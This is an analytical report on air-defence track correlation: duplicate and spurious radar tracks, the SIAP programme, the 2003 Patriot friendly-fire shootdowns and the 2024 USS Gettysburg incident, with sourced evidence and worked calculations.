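One JCIET exercise involved nearly 2,000 people and concentrated on targets whose coordinates differed between systems. *Team evaluates combat identification*, by Small and Gresback, gives the example of a Joint STARS radar aircraft and a Predator drone that find the same enemy target but place it a kilometre apart. Software using the 215 m gate from the earlier example would treat those reports as two targets.

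### Why the 1999 units saw double

Masinsin considers poor alignment to north the most basic cause of duplicates, which agrees with the theory. However, he overstates the displacement when he writes that an error of a few milliradians becomes tens of kilometres at long range. Each milliradian displaces a track by a thousandth of its range, so an error of 3 milliradians at 400 km displaces it by 1.2 km. Displacing it by 10 km at that range would take an error of about 1.4°. His conclusion still holds, because 1.2 km is more than five times the radius of the example gate.

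Duplicates also arose because each service's software applied the association rules differently. When two fighters that share one track separate, the software has to start a second track. Units that do this at different moments, or under different conditions, will report different counts even if their radars are perfectly aligned.

Units also missed each other's messages. In one sample, the cruiser USS Horne's connectivity with other units on Link 11 ranged from less than 15% to 80%, depending on the radio frequency. Masinsin gives this as one reason the units' pictures differed. The missed messages probably produced duplicates too, because a unit that doesn't receive another's track may report the aircraft under a new number.

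Translation between data links added identity errors. Link 16 had eight identity categories and Link 11 had only four, counting "pending". Only Link 16 had "suspect", so when a unit forwarded a suspect track to a Link 11 user, that user's system might show it as "hostile" or "unknown", or not show it at all. Two reports of one aircraft could then disagree about its identity even though both began with the same label. Operators had to settle these conflicts by voice, which took time they needed for real attackers.

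Duplicates can hide aircraft. The Marine Corps air operations centre of the time could store 250 tracks and discarded any beyond that without showing them to the operator. In a Navy experiment off Virginia, traffic from Norfolk's airport and a nearby naval air station exceeded the limit at busy times. If each aircraft had 1.25 tracks on average, 200 aircraft would have filled the store, and any others might not have been displayed.

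### The programme to fix the picture

These failures led to the SIAP programme, which produced the measures of ambiguity and spurious share. A council of senior officers approved its engineering task force in March 2000, and the Pentagon chartered it that October. According to the U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2002), existing systems did not provide one track for each object.

The task force delivered its plan in August 2001, and the Pentagon agreed to fund the changes starting in 2003. The plan divided the fixes into blocks. Block 0 dealt with association rules, formation tracks, identity categories and conflicts between identities, which are similar to the problems Masinsin had described. Block 1 included "further reduction of dual tracks", so the engineers evidently expected duplicates to remain after Block 0.

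The task force received $3.5 million in 2001 and $42.7 million in 2002, with a request for $74.0 million for 2003. The U.S. Navy's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2003) for SIAP shows the programme moving from the task force to the Navy, with planned funding of $15.1 million in 2004 and less than $1 million in 2006. Work may have continued despite this decline, because the individual services were responsible for installing the fixes in their own weapons. But the lower funding makes the results harder to follow, and these budget documents don't give the number of duplicates the fixes removed.

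The public record of the programme also omits the required values. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force reproduced the official requirement for tracks per aircraft with "XX" as the minimum standard and "YY" as the goal. The letters may replace classified numbers or numbers that nobody had yet agreed on. An outsider who obtained a measured ambiguity of 1.2 tracks per aircraft therefore could not tell whether the system had passed.

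### The problem of unlisted aircraft

Spurious tracks are hard to count in an exercise because instruments record the positions of the participating aircraft but not those of unrelated airliners. Masinsin estimates that 90% of the air traffic in a typical coastal region is commercial. At that ratio, there would be about 180 other aircraft for every 20 military ones, although an exercise area would normally have fewer.

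Suppose a unit holds 40 tracks. Analysts match 26 of them to the 20 instrumented aircraft, which gives an ambiguity of 1.3 for those aircraft. The meaning of the other 14 depends on what was there:

| What the 14 tracks followed | Spurious share | Ambiguity for all aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 14 airliners | 0% | 1.18 |
| 7 airliners with two tracks each | 0% | 1.48 |
| Nothing | 35% | 1.30 |

The analysts can therefore report a fairly firm figure for duplicates on their own aircraft, while the spurious share could be anywhere from zero to 35%. The duplicate figure may still be too high, because when an airliner passes close to an instrumented fighter, the scoring software may assign the airliner's track to the fighter and record a false duplicate.

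Records from civil air traffic control would identify many of the unlisted aircraft, but would help less with small drones, balloons and light aircraft that broadcast nothing. Weather can also look like a slow target. Masinsin describes clear-air turbulence that gives a radar echo the size of a small aircraft's and appears to move at about 60 knots, roughly the speed of a small drone. Without an independent sensor, a tester may not be able to tell whether such a track was spurious or followed an unlisted drone.

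Civil testers have the same difficulty. Gertz and Kaminsky got a general, qualitative impression of a tracker's performance from recordings of live traffic.

When a live exercise has no instruments, the SIAP task force suggests comparing one unit's picture with another's, or checking whether each unit's picture stays consistent over time. These checks catch a duplicate that only one unit displays but miss one that all units share. Commonality, the task force's measure of agreement, also misses shared duplicates. If every unit shows the same aircraft as tracks 101 and 102, with matching positions and identities, the picture scores 100%. The default tolerances were also very loose, at 5 minutes of latitude or longitude (about 9 km north to south) and 20,000 feet of altitude.

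The ambiguity figure also depends on how it is averaged, so readers can't interpret a published figure without knowing the method. A ten-hour recording, for example, might contain two aircraft with one track each for nine hours, then 40 aircraft with 60 tracks for the last hour. A plain average over time gives an ambiguity of 1.05. The task force weights each moment by the number of tracked aircraft, which gives 1.34. The weighted figure is more useful for air defence because operators most need an accurate count when there are many aircraft.

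An exercise may also make the picture look better than it would in war. JCIET held a debriefing after each day's missions so that crews could adjust their procedures and systems before the next day. If a team finds a misaligned radar on Monday and corrects it by Tuesday, the average duplicate rate for the week will be lower than what an unprepared unit would see on its first day of combat.

Live exercises are also expensive. JCIET cost $13.0 million in 2002, and the SIAP task force expected few opportunities to use live forces. It planned to rely more on simulations and on real equipment connected in laboratories, and to check their results against those from live exercises. Outside researchers cannot make that check while the live results are classified, so simulations like those in the previous section have no military benchmark.

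### Fielded systems

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) uses the approach described earlier, building one network track from shared radar measurements. Masinsin reports that this gave continuous, precise tracks and kept identities attached to fighters even in close manoeuvres, but doesn't give a rate of duplicates.

But CEC was built to guide missiles, and its tracks lacked information that commanders needed, such as the orders given to other units. The Marine Corps therefore planned to match CEC tracks with tracks from the ordinary data links and add the missing details. This matching requires the association test again, so it can again produce duplicates.

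Grant, writing in 2002 for the laboratory that developed CEC, cites independent simulations in which major air-defence sensors left out of the network only made the shared picture less clear and less consistent. The laboratory had an interest in more units joining, but the result fits the reporting rules described earlier, under which one misaligned unit can send a duplicate to the whole network. A navy could therefore equip most of its ships with CEC and still receive duplicates from an allied ship or an army battery that lacks it.

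Shephard Media's *Northrop’s IBCS tested in joint environment* describes a live exercise of the US Army's IBCS with the Marine Corps. The system combined air, ground and marine sensors, corrected radar biases and separated objects that were close together. These abilities can help reduce both duplicates and merged tracks. But the article gives no figures for either error, and the system reportedly identified only a dozen aircraft and drones, far fewer than in a large raid.

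The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) assesses systems such as CEC, Aegis, the E-2D radar aircraft and IBCS individually. Its reports are a much better basis for judging any one of them than trade articles or accounts from the 1990s.

In *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examines the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors and weapons across all the services. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), GAO's main criticism is that the Pentagon had no comprehensive framework for monitoring progress or coordinating investment. Such a framework could measure duplicate tracks, among other things, since an added sensor helps only if the software can match its reports with those from existing sensors.

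In a separate review of the systems that show pilots where friendly ground troops are, GAO found that the Pentagon had formally assessed only two of ten approved changes to make digital systems work together. Neither assessment reproduced what a technically advanced opponent could do. The review covers support for ground troops, so it provides little direct evidence about the air picture, but Block 0 also depended on separate services putting agreed changes into their own equipment.

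GAO's most recent finding on tracks themselves is that the Space Development Agency had yet to demonstrate timely and accurate satellite tracks of the kind needed against hypersonic missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks in pricey satellite tracking* (2026). The agency plans to form two-dimensional tracks on the satellites and three-dimensional ones on the ground. A single satellite mainly measures direction, so several missiles in flight could produce the false crossings described earlier. GAO's criticism is that the agency hasn't shown the tracks work, not that it counts missiles twice.

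### Recent trials of AI and air command

In October 2025 NATO tried out a new way of running air operations in its exercise Steadfast Duel, with three air operations centres working around the clock. *Exercise STEADFAST DUEL 2025* (2026), a factsheet from JALLC, the alliance's lessons-learned centre, covers the writing of daily flying orders, staffing, communications and terminology. It has no figures on tracks, and the full report is classified.

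A US Air Force experiment the following month dealt more directly with AI. *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*, from DefenseScoop, describes Capstone 2025, held in Nevada with the other US services and forces from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Crews used Palantir's AI-enabled software to revise missions and match weapons with targets. The squadron commander said the tools helped operators make faster and more accurate decisions. The article gives no measure of that accuracy or of how well the software counted aircraft or other targets.

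The missing figure matters more now that Maven Smart System, one of the Palantir tools, can receive the J-series messages that Link 16 uses. Duplicates on Link 16 can therefore reach this AI tool, which may recommend a weapon for each track. The participants worked through a prepared scenario, so the organisers presumably knew how many targets it contained. They could have compared that number with the number of tracks in Maven, and unlisted airliners would not have affected the comparison.

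## Case report: false missile tracks on Patriot radars in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence crews mistook two friendly jets for enemy missiles and shot them down. They destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In the weeks around these shootdowns, Patriot screens also showed many missiles that did not exist.

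The two shootdowns probably had different causes. A single battery with poor links to other units misidentified the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre all reported the same missile, and each report made the other units more confident.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. Its computer calculates the height, speed and path of each object, classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile, and puts the matching symbol on the operators' screen. Several batteries report to a battalion command centre.

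According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's task in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries, which engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while its aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If every battery had seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile.

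*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Those two losses were a small fraction of the 41,000 sorties flown, one in 20,500, but a large share of the engagements because there were so few real missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootdowns.

### False missiles before the shootdowns

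Much of the public information about the false tracks comes from Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes two kinds of error he saw in Kuwait before the invasion. Sometimes the radar showed a friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile. More often it showed a missile where there was nothing, which the Army called a "spurious" track.

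Once, soldiers were watching a missile symbol when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer wrote daily reports on the problem for higher command. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice, so crews had to learn to recognize them on the job.

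A battery in Jordan had already encountered the problem. The Army acknowledged in an internal briefing, which it put on a public website by mistake, that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about it.

Patriot batteries fired on at least one false track. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms*, an article on Military.com, quotes a log from about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost. A battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and launched a missile before the crew could override the system. US Space Command then confirmed that the target had not existed. A log entry made at the time is better evidence than a soldier's later recollection. If the entry is accurate, Hawley's total of 11 engagements omits this one, and three of 12 were mistakes.

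### The Tornado

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. At 02:48 local time the Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq, was descending through about 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait. The symbol on the Patriot screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew interrogated the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

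The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its lack of a reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) signals. The classification criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the missiles that Iraq was known to have.

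IFF should still have prevented the engagement. The board concluded that the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. This may have made the codes harder to obtain. It also left the crew without the wider air picture, which the board thought would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

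Waiting might have been enough. The board judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed.

This error belongs under wrong identity in the earlier table. The battery had one track for one aircraft, and too little information from other units. In the published account, false corroboration played no part, and the error can be explained without a false echo.

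Army sources instead told Riggs that the screen had shown a cruise missile, though elsewhere in the same article he writes that both lost jets had appeared as ballistic missiles. The British account is more reliable because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. The British account also explains why a unit with no air-defence role could fire, since the self-defence rule covered anti-radiation missiles.

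American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the mistake to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board, by contrast, listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, several of which concerned Patriot's software, rules and training.

### The F/A-18

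After the Tornado was lost, Patriot commanders wanted a "second look" before any launch. Hawley explains that they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Ten days later, shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's published summary. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion command centre, which marked one jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, also detected the jet, mistook it for a missile and concluded that the battery was the target. The reports made operators in all three places "increasingly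 confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

The two batteries' agreement was weak evidence that the object was a missile, because both used the same type of radar and classification software and could easily make the same mistake.

NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that, according to the summary, the command centre ordered the threatened battery to "launch status" and two interceptors were launched, in violation of the proper procedures for obtaining that status. The interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The summary gives no details of the violation.

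Hawley's account may explain the launch. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" so that they would be prepared if he decided to engage. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. If this is correct, nobody separately decided to shoot, and the standby rule removed the second look it was supposed to provide.

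Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different version, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses. In this version, Patriot recommended firing and an operator approved "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. Hawley's version fits the phrase "launch status" better, but Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, had briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance within a year of the war, so his account can't be dismissed. Better training and displays would address a crew's readiness to approve, but preventing accidental firing requires a control that clearly separates preparing from shooting.

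Hawley also disagrees with Central Command's summary, according to which operators mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley writes that the system reported a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference with the radar. If Hawley is right, the track was spurious and the real aircraft was somewhere nearby.

### Postol's proposed mechanism

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and long-standing critic of Patriot, had suggested how interference could produce such a track. The idea is informed speculation, which he presented in a set of diagrams titled *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*.

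A radar finds an object's range by timing the echo of a pulse. It multiplies the time by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse travels out and back. Suppose radars A and B, of the same type and in the same operating mode, are both tracking one aircraft. Some of B's pulse bounces off the aircraft and reaches A. If A treats this as an echo of its own pulse, it records a second object in the same direction as the aircraft but at a different range.

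Postol writes the extra path as

dL = c dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the difference in time between the two pulses, and dR is the difference in the distances they travel. The false object, or ghost, appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. If B's pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after A's own echo, the extra path is 300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s, or 30 km, and the ghost appears 15 km too far away.

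The ghost also appears too high, because A places it along the same upward line of sight as the aircraft. For example, an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km and a ground distance of 25 km has a direct range of about 27 km. Its ghost is then at a range of 42 km and an altitude of nearly 16 km, higher than most aircraft fly.

To look like a missile, the ghost must also descend quickly. If the aircraft flies level towards the radar at 250 m/s and the delay stays at 0.1 milliseconds, the ghost slowly climbs. If the delay shrinks to 0.02 milliseconds over 20 seconds because the two radars' timing drifts, the ghost approaches at about 840 m/s and loses 4 km of altitude, much like a ballistic missile. In his own example, Postol compares a ghost from a Mach 0.85 aircraft with the paths of Iraq's short-range Al-Samoud and Al Fatah missiles.

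The batteries' placement also favoured false tracks. Postol estimated their positions from an Army slide and assumed that their radars could search no lower than three degrees above the horizon. Under that limit, a battery could detect an aircraft at 30,000 feet from about 150 km away, so many batteries would have overlapping coverage of high-flying jets. In *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a Washington think tank, said that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close together.

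Hawley's mention of interference supports Postol's general idea, though it doesn't confirm that one radar's pulses reached another in this way. The mechanism also doesn't easily explain why several batteries agreed. If B's pulse reaches A 0.1 milliseconds late, A sees a ghost 15 km beyond the aircraft. A's pulse then reaches B 0.1 milliseconds early, so B sees a ghost 15 km nearer than the aircraft. With both radars on the same side of the aircraft, the two ghosts are about 30 km apart, too far for any sensible association test to join them. Pike told Riggs that "every radar was reporting a separate track", which fits this geometry much better than a single missile confirmed by every battery does.

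The ghost explanation also has to account for how the interceptors hit a real jet. Postol told MIT Technology Review that they had made large course corrections to reach the aircraft, which he took as evidence of a separate fault in their homing. The interceptors would have needed such corrections if the crew had fired at a ghost 15 km away, but not if the computer had mislabelled the jet itself, because they would then have been heading for it from the start. Flight data would therefore help to decide between the two explanations, but the article gives none.

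The official documents neither confirm nor refute Postol. Central Command's summary doesn't explain the misidentification. The Defense Science Board's unclassified summary doesn't mention interference, and says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The task force heard a briefing devoted to the F/A-18, and may have reached a firmer conclusion in its full report, which is classified. But according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders had been working. If so, the recordings that could have distinguished a ghost from a mislabelled aircraft may never have existed.

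### What the Defense Science Board blamed

The task force called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, which included a third case in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. One was that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, a problem already seen in training exercises. Another was that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

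The remaining shortfall was in association. The task force wrote that the links, the information architecture and the ability to correlate tracks from different sensors were "simply not there", although people tend to assume that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft routinely exchange data and match their tracks. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", able to consult only its battalion headquarters, and sometimes only over a weak connection.

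This suggests one way better fusion could have saved the F/A-18. An AWACS crew may well have been tracking the jet as a friendly aircraft. If software had matched that track with the supposed missile, operators could have seen the conflict between "friend" and "missile" before anyone operated the launchers. But if the missile was a ghost track 15 km from the jet, even a good association test would have kept the two tracks separate, and the screen would have shown both a friendly aircraft and a missile.

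The engineers trying to build the Single Integrated Air Picture briefed the task force twice, and the combat identification exercise team briefed it once. Another briefing covered limits that Pentagon regulations placed on track correlation, so some of the obstacles were apparently regulatory.

### One confirmed missile and fifteen unconfirmed ones

Riggs left Echo Battery before 2 April, and his account of the shootdown relies on unnamed sources. They told him that Echo's screen showed a highly credible ballistic missile track, unlike any false one the crew had seen. The symbol indicated that several Patriot batteries were tracking the target. The computer had also calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. The command centre confirmed the track and had the launchers readied. The crew could have opened a display of the target's speed to see whether it was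 flying like a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery was tracking the other F/A-18. Its symbol had changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". Alpha had orders to launch, but it was farther from the supposed threat and had more time. Its officers waited to look at the flight data, and the jet survived.

The next day Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo had lost contact with the command centre, which gave it authority to fire on its own. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

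| | Echo, 2 April | Alpha, 2 April | Echo, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles reported | one | one | fifteen |
| Apparent support | other batteries and command centre | order to launch | none, contact lost |
| Time available | seconds | longer | not given |
| Response | fired | checked data, held fire | held fire |

In these three episodes, apparent confirmation seems to have persuaded crews more than the number of missiles reported. That is reasonable up to a point. The Defense Science Board counted only nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas in the whole war, so fifteen at once was hardly believable and was a sign of a malfunction. A single missile, by contrast, was what the crews expected, especially near Karbala, where intelligence briefings had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads.

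But Echo's restraint has simpler explanations. Its crew had fired on a friendly jet the night before and had probably learned of it by then. Because contact had been lost, no one was telling them to prepare their launchers either. The three events differ in too many ways to show how much the number of tracks mattered. The experiments described in the section after next are better suited to separating such causes.

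The same reasoning would also fail to protect a crew facing an opponent with hundreds of missiles and drones. Fifteen tracks would be plausible in that case, so the crew could no longer recognize an inflated count by its size.

Some parts of the story are better supported than others. Central Command's summary, published ten months after Riggs's article, supports his sources on the main points: more than one battery reported the missile, the command centre agreed, and the battery that fired believed itself to be the target. Hawley independently describes an order that led to an automatic launch. This agreement is reassuring, but less so than it looks, because the investigators and the reporter probably both relied on the memories of the same soldiers. Only the unnamed sources describe Alpha's decision and the fifteen missiles. They may have wanted to defend crews others were blaming, while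 Raytheon and the Army had their own reasons to say little.

Distrust of the radar tracks could also lead soldiers to doubt real missiles. When a Patriot battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war on 20 March, a soldier in the control station at first wondered whether it was real, he told Riggs's team.

### The false targets of 1991

Patriot batteries had fired at false targets twelve years earlier, in the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a later review of records from that war, counts 20 false target detections, all within the first week of the air war. The batteries fired 22 missiles at them according to one account, and 24 according to an official cited in another.

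An Army official explained the cause in 1992. The back of the radar unit was open to stray signals, and software flaws let the computer process them as targets. The signals came from AWACS aircraft, jamming pods on fighters, airport radars, test equipment and communications systems. Technicians fitted makeshift shrouds to the backs of the radars, and programmers changed the software.

At first, computers controlled when the Patriots fired, with no role for the soldiers. Patriot units then switched to manual engagement. The review found no evidence of firing at false targets after 23 January and presumes that the equipment and software fixes were responsible. Because the units also switched to manual engagement, the record doesn't show how much each change contributed.

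People mistook false tracks for real missiles at the time. On 18 January 1991, two days before the first real ballistic missile attack in the theatre, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia was credited with the first successful Scud interception. One Army report claimed that three missiles had been fired at Dhahran, and that Patriots had engaged one while another hit an area where US troops were housed. The review found only one record from the period that correctly identified the reports as false.

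The 1991 events show that outside signals could create targets on a Patriot radar, which makes interference in 2003 more plausible. They don't establish Postol's mechanism, because the 1991 signals entered through the back of the antenna and didn't need an aircraft to reflect them, and the Army had upgraded the system by 2003.

### Training and automation

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and was not surprised by the shootdowns. The system can run semi-automatically, with an operator authorizing each engagement, or automatically, firing unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there, and in a nuclear war a mistaken launch would have been an acceptable risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning fighters,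 where objects are much harder to classify.

Early studies, to which Hawley contributed, found that the automatic logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it advised against using automatic mode. Ballistic missiles changed this, because engaging one requires calculations too fast and complex for people to make. Hawley argues that the Army became complacent after the apparent success of 1991. His call for caution in 1992 had no effect.

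By his account, the Army gave crews the job of supervising the computer without preparing them for it. An Army general described this job to Hawley's laboratory as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The British board reached a similar conclusion about the crew's preparation in the Tornado case. Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats rather than false alarms.

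After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the evidence that the missile track was false was much clearer in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. It argues that contractors finalize the design before soldiers can try it, so problems emerge when changes are slow and expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for it and fielded it anyway. The same process can also let a real missile through. In 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software grew the longer the system ran, and a battery failed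 to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart.

This adds usefully to Hawley's argument, because better-trained crews could not have corrected the criteria used to classify the Tornado. But it explains less about the F/A-18. Commanders in the field improvised the standby rule within days, and on Hawley's account that rule turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

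The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and the Army later changed its procedures. Brookings reports that crews may now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The computer's classification therefore still largely determines how much human attention a target gets. In 2003 the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18, or a false track near it, as a ballistic missile.

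## Other case reports: shootdowns and false alarms compared

The table covers seven cases other than the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They date from 1939 to September 2026 and involve warships, fighter squadrons, nuclear-warning sensors and a civilian airport. For each case, the table compares what was actually there with what people saw on the screen or plotting table.

| Case | Really there | On the screen | Main error | Other evidence | Response |
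|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barking Creek, 1939 | British fighters | enemy raids, growing in number | wrong position and identity | none in time | RAF pilots shot down two British fighters |
| Thule, 1960 | the Moon | missile attack | wrong range and identity | Soviet leader was in New York | officers waited |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | sunlight on clouds | five missiles | spurious tracks | implausibly small attack, no radar confirmation | duty officer reported a false alarm |
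| USS Vincennes, 1988 | one airliner | one track, at first with two numbers | wrong identity | another ship judged it harmless | captain fired, 290 people died |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | two US jets | two tracks | wrong identity | friendly markings seen elsewhere in the group | captain fired, one jet lost |
| Kuwait, 2026 | three US jets | not established | not established | not established | friendly forces shot down all three |
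| Poland and Lithuania, 2026 | bird flocks | possible drones | wrong identity | aircraft sent to check | airspace restricted, airport halted |

Wrong identity is the commonest error here. Only at Barking Creek did the defenders' own response add to the number of supposed attackers.

### USS Gettysburg

USS Gettysburg is a cruiser with Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system. In December 2024 it directed air defence for the warships around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. On 22 December Gettysburg shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18 Super Hornets and narrowly missed another.

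The Navy published its investigation a year later. Its short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning sailors failed to challenge a mistake. The summary doesn't mention tracks or IFF. The 152-page full report covers them, but Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four reports the Navy released that day.

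The group had just carried out its first strike on Houthi positions, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that all the strike aircraft had landed by 21:51 UTC on 21 December, but two fighter patrols, some jets working as tankers and an E-2D radar aircraft were still in the air. Air Force Times reports that Gettysburg's watch team believed every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier.

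At 23:23 UTC, already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, both Super Hornets coming in to land. Within about two minutes it announced that it was engaging the first and launched an SM-2 missile. It fired at the second about 40 seconds later. The first jet was at 2,000 feet and 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet.

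The crew of the first jet saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone, but ejected when it turned towards them. The second crew used their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind their jet. All four airmen survived. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* adds that the ship tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

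On this evidence, the count was right. There were two jets and two tracks, so ambiguity was 1, but both identities were wrong. None of the published accounts describes a duplicate track on either jet, though the redacted passages could describe one.

#### Why the jets looked unknown

The Super Hornets' IFF replies and their Link 16 messages, in which each aircraft reports its own position and identity, should have marked them as friendly. Both kinds of message reach the ship separately from the radar echo, so software must associate them with the right radar track before the symbol on the screen can change to "friend".

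That step was unreliable on Gettysburg. Sailors told investigators about faults including out-of-date IFF replies, missing replies in the encrypted mode, "IFF not correlating with CEC, and IFF spiral tracks", according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. CEC is the Cooperative Engagement Capability, the Navy's radar-sharing network.

When correlation fails, the software may discard the IFF reply, in which case the radar track stays "unknown" and the count is correct. If it keeps the reply as a separate track, the screen shows a friend and an unknown close together, and one jet counts as two. The sailors' words fit either result. TWZ doesn't define "spiral tracks". One guess is that the phrase means a plotted path that curls away from the aircraft's real one. The IFF position would then keep drifting out of the gate around the radar track, which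 would explain the failure to correlate.

Shukla reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 encrypted IFF failures a day during the week before the shootdown. Five more occurred in the last five hours, and nobody reported those to the strike group. Link 16 was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 UTC. It was apparently working again two hours before the shots, but investigators still listed a problem with its position messages among the causes.

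Business Insider reports that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment. The problems affected track reporting, identification and mutual tracking, in which several units follow the same objects. Duplicate tracks would be likely under those conditions, but Business Insider gives no figure.

Other sensors were little help. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a fault in the E-2D's radar and a helicopter landing on the cruiser that reduced the ship's radar coverage. The article also says that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with these details. The watch was also changing over, and according to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was faulty.

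This ignorance matters because a missing reply is weaker evidence of a threat when the equipment may have failed. Suppose a friendly jet answers IFF 99% of the time when the ship's equipment works, and a cruise missile never answers. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If the equipment has a 10% chance of being down, a friendly jet will appear silent about 11% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 9.

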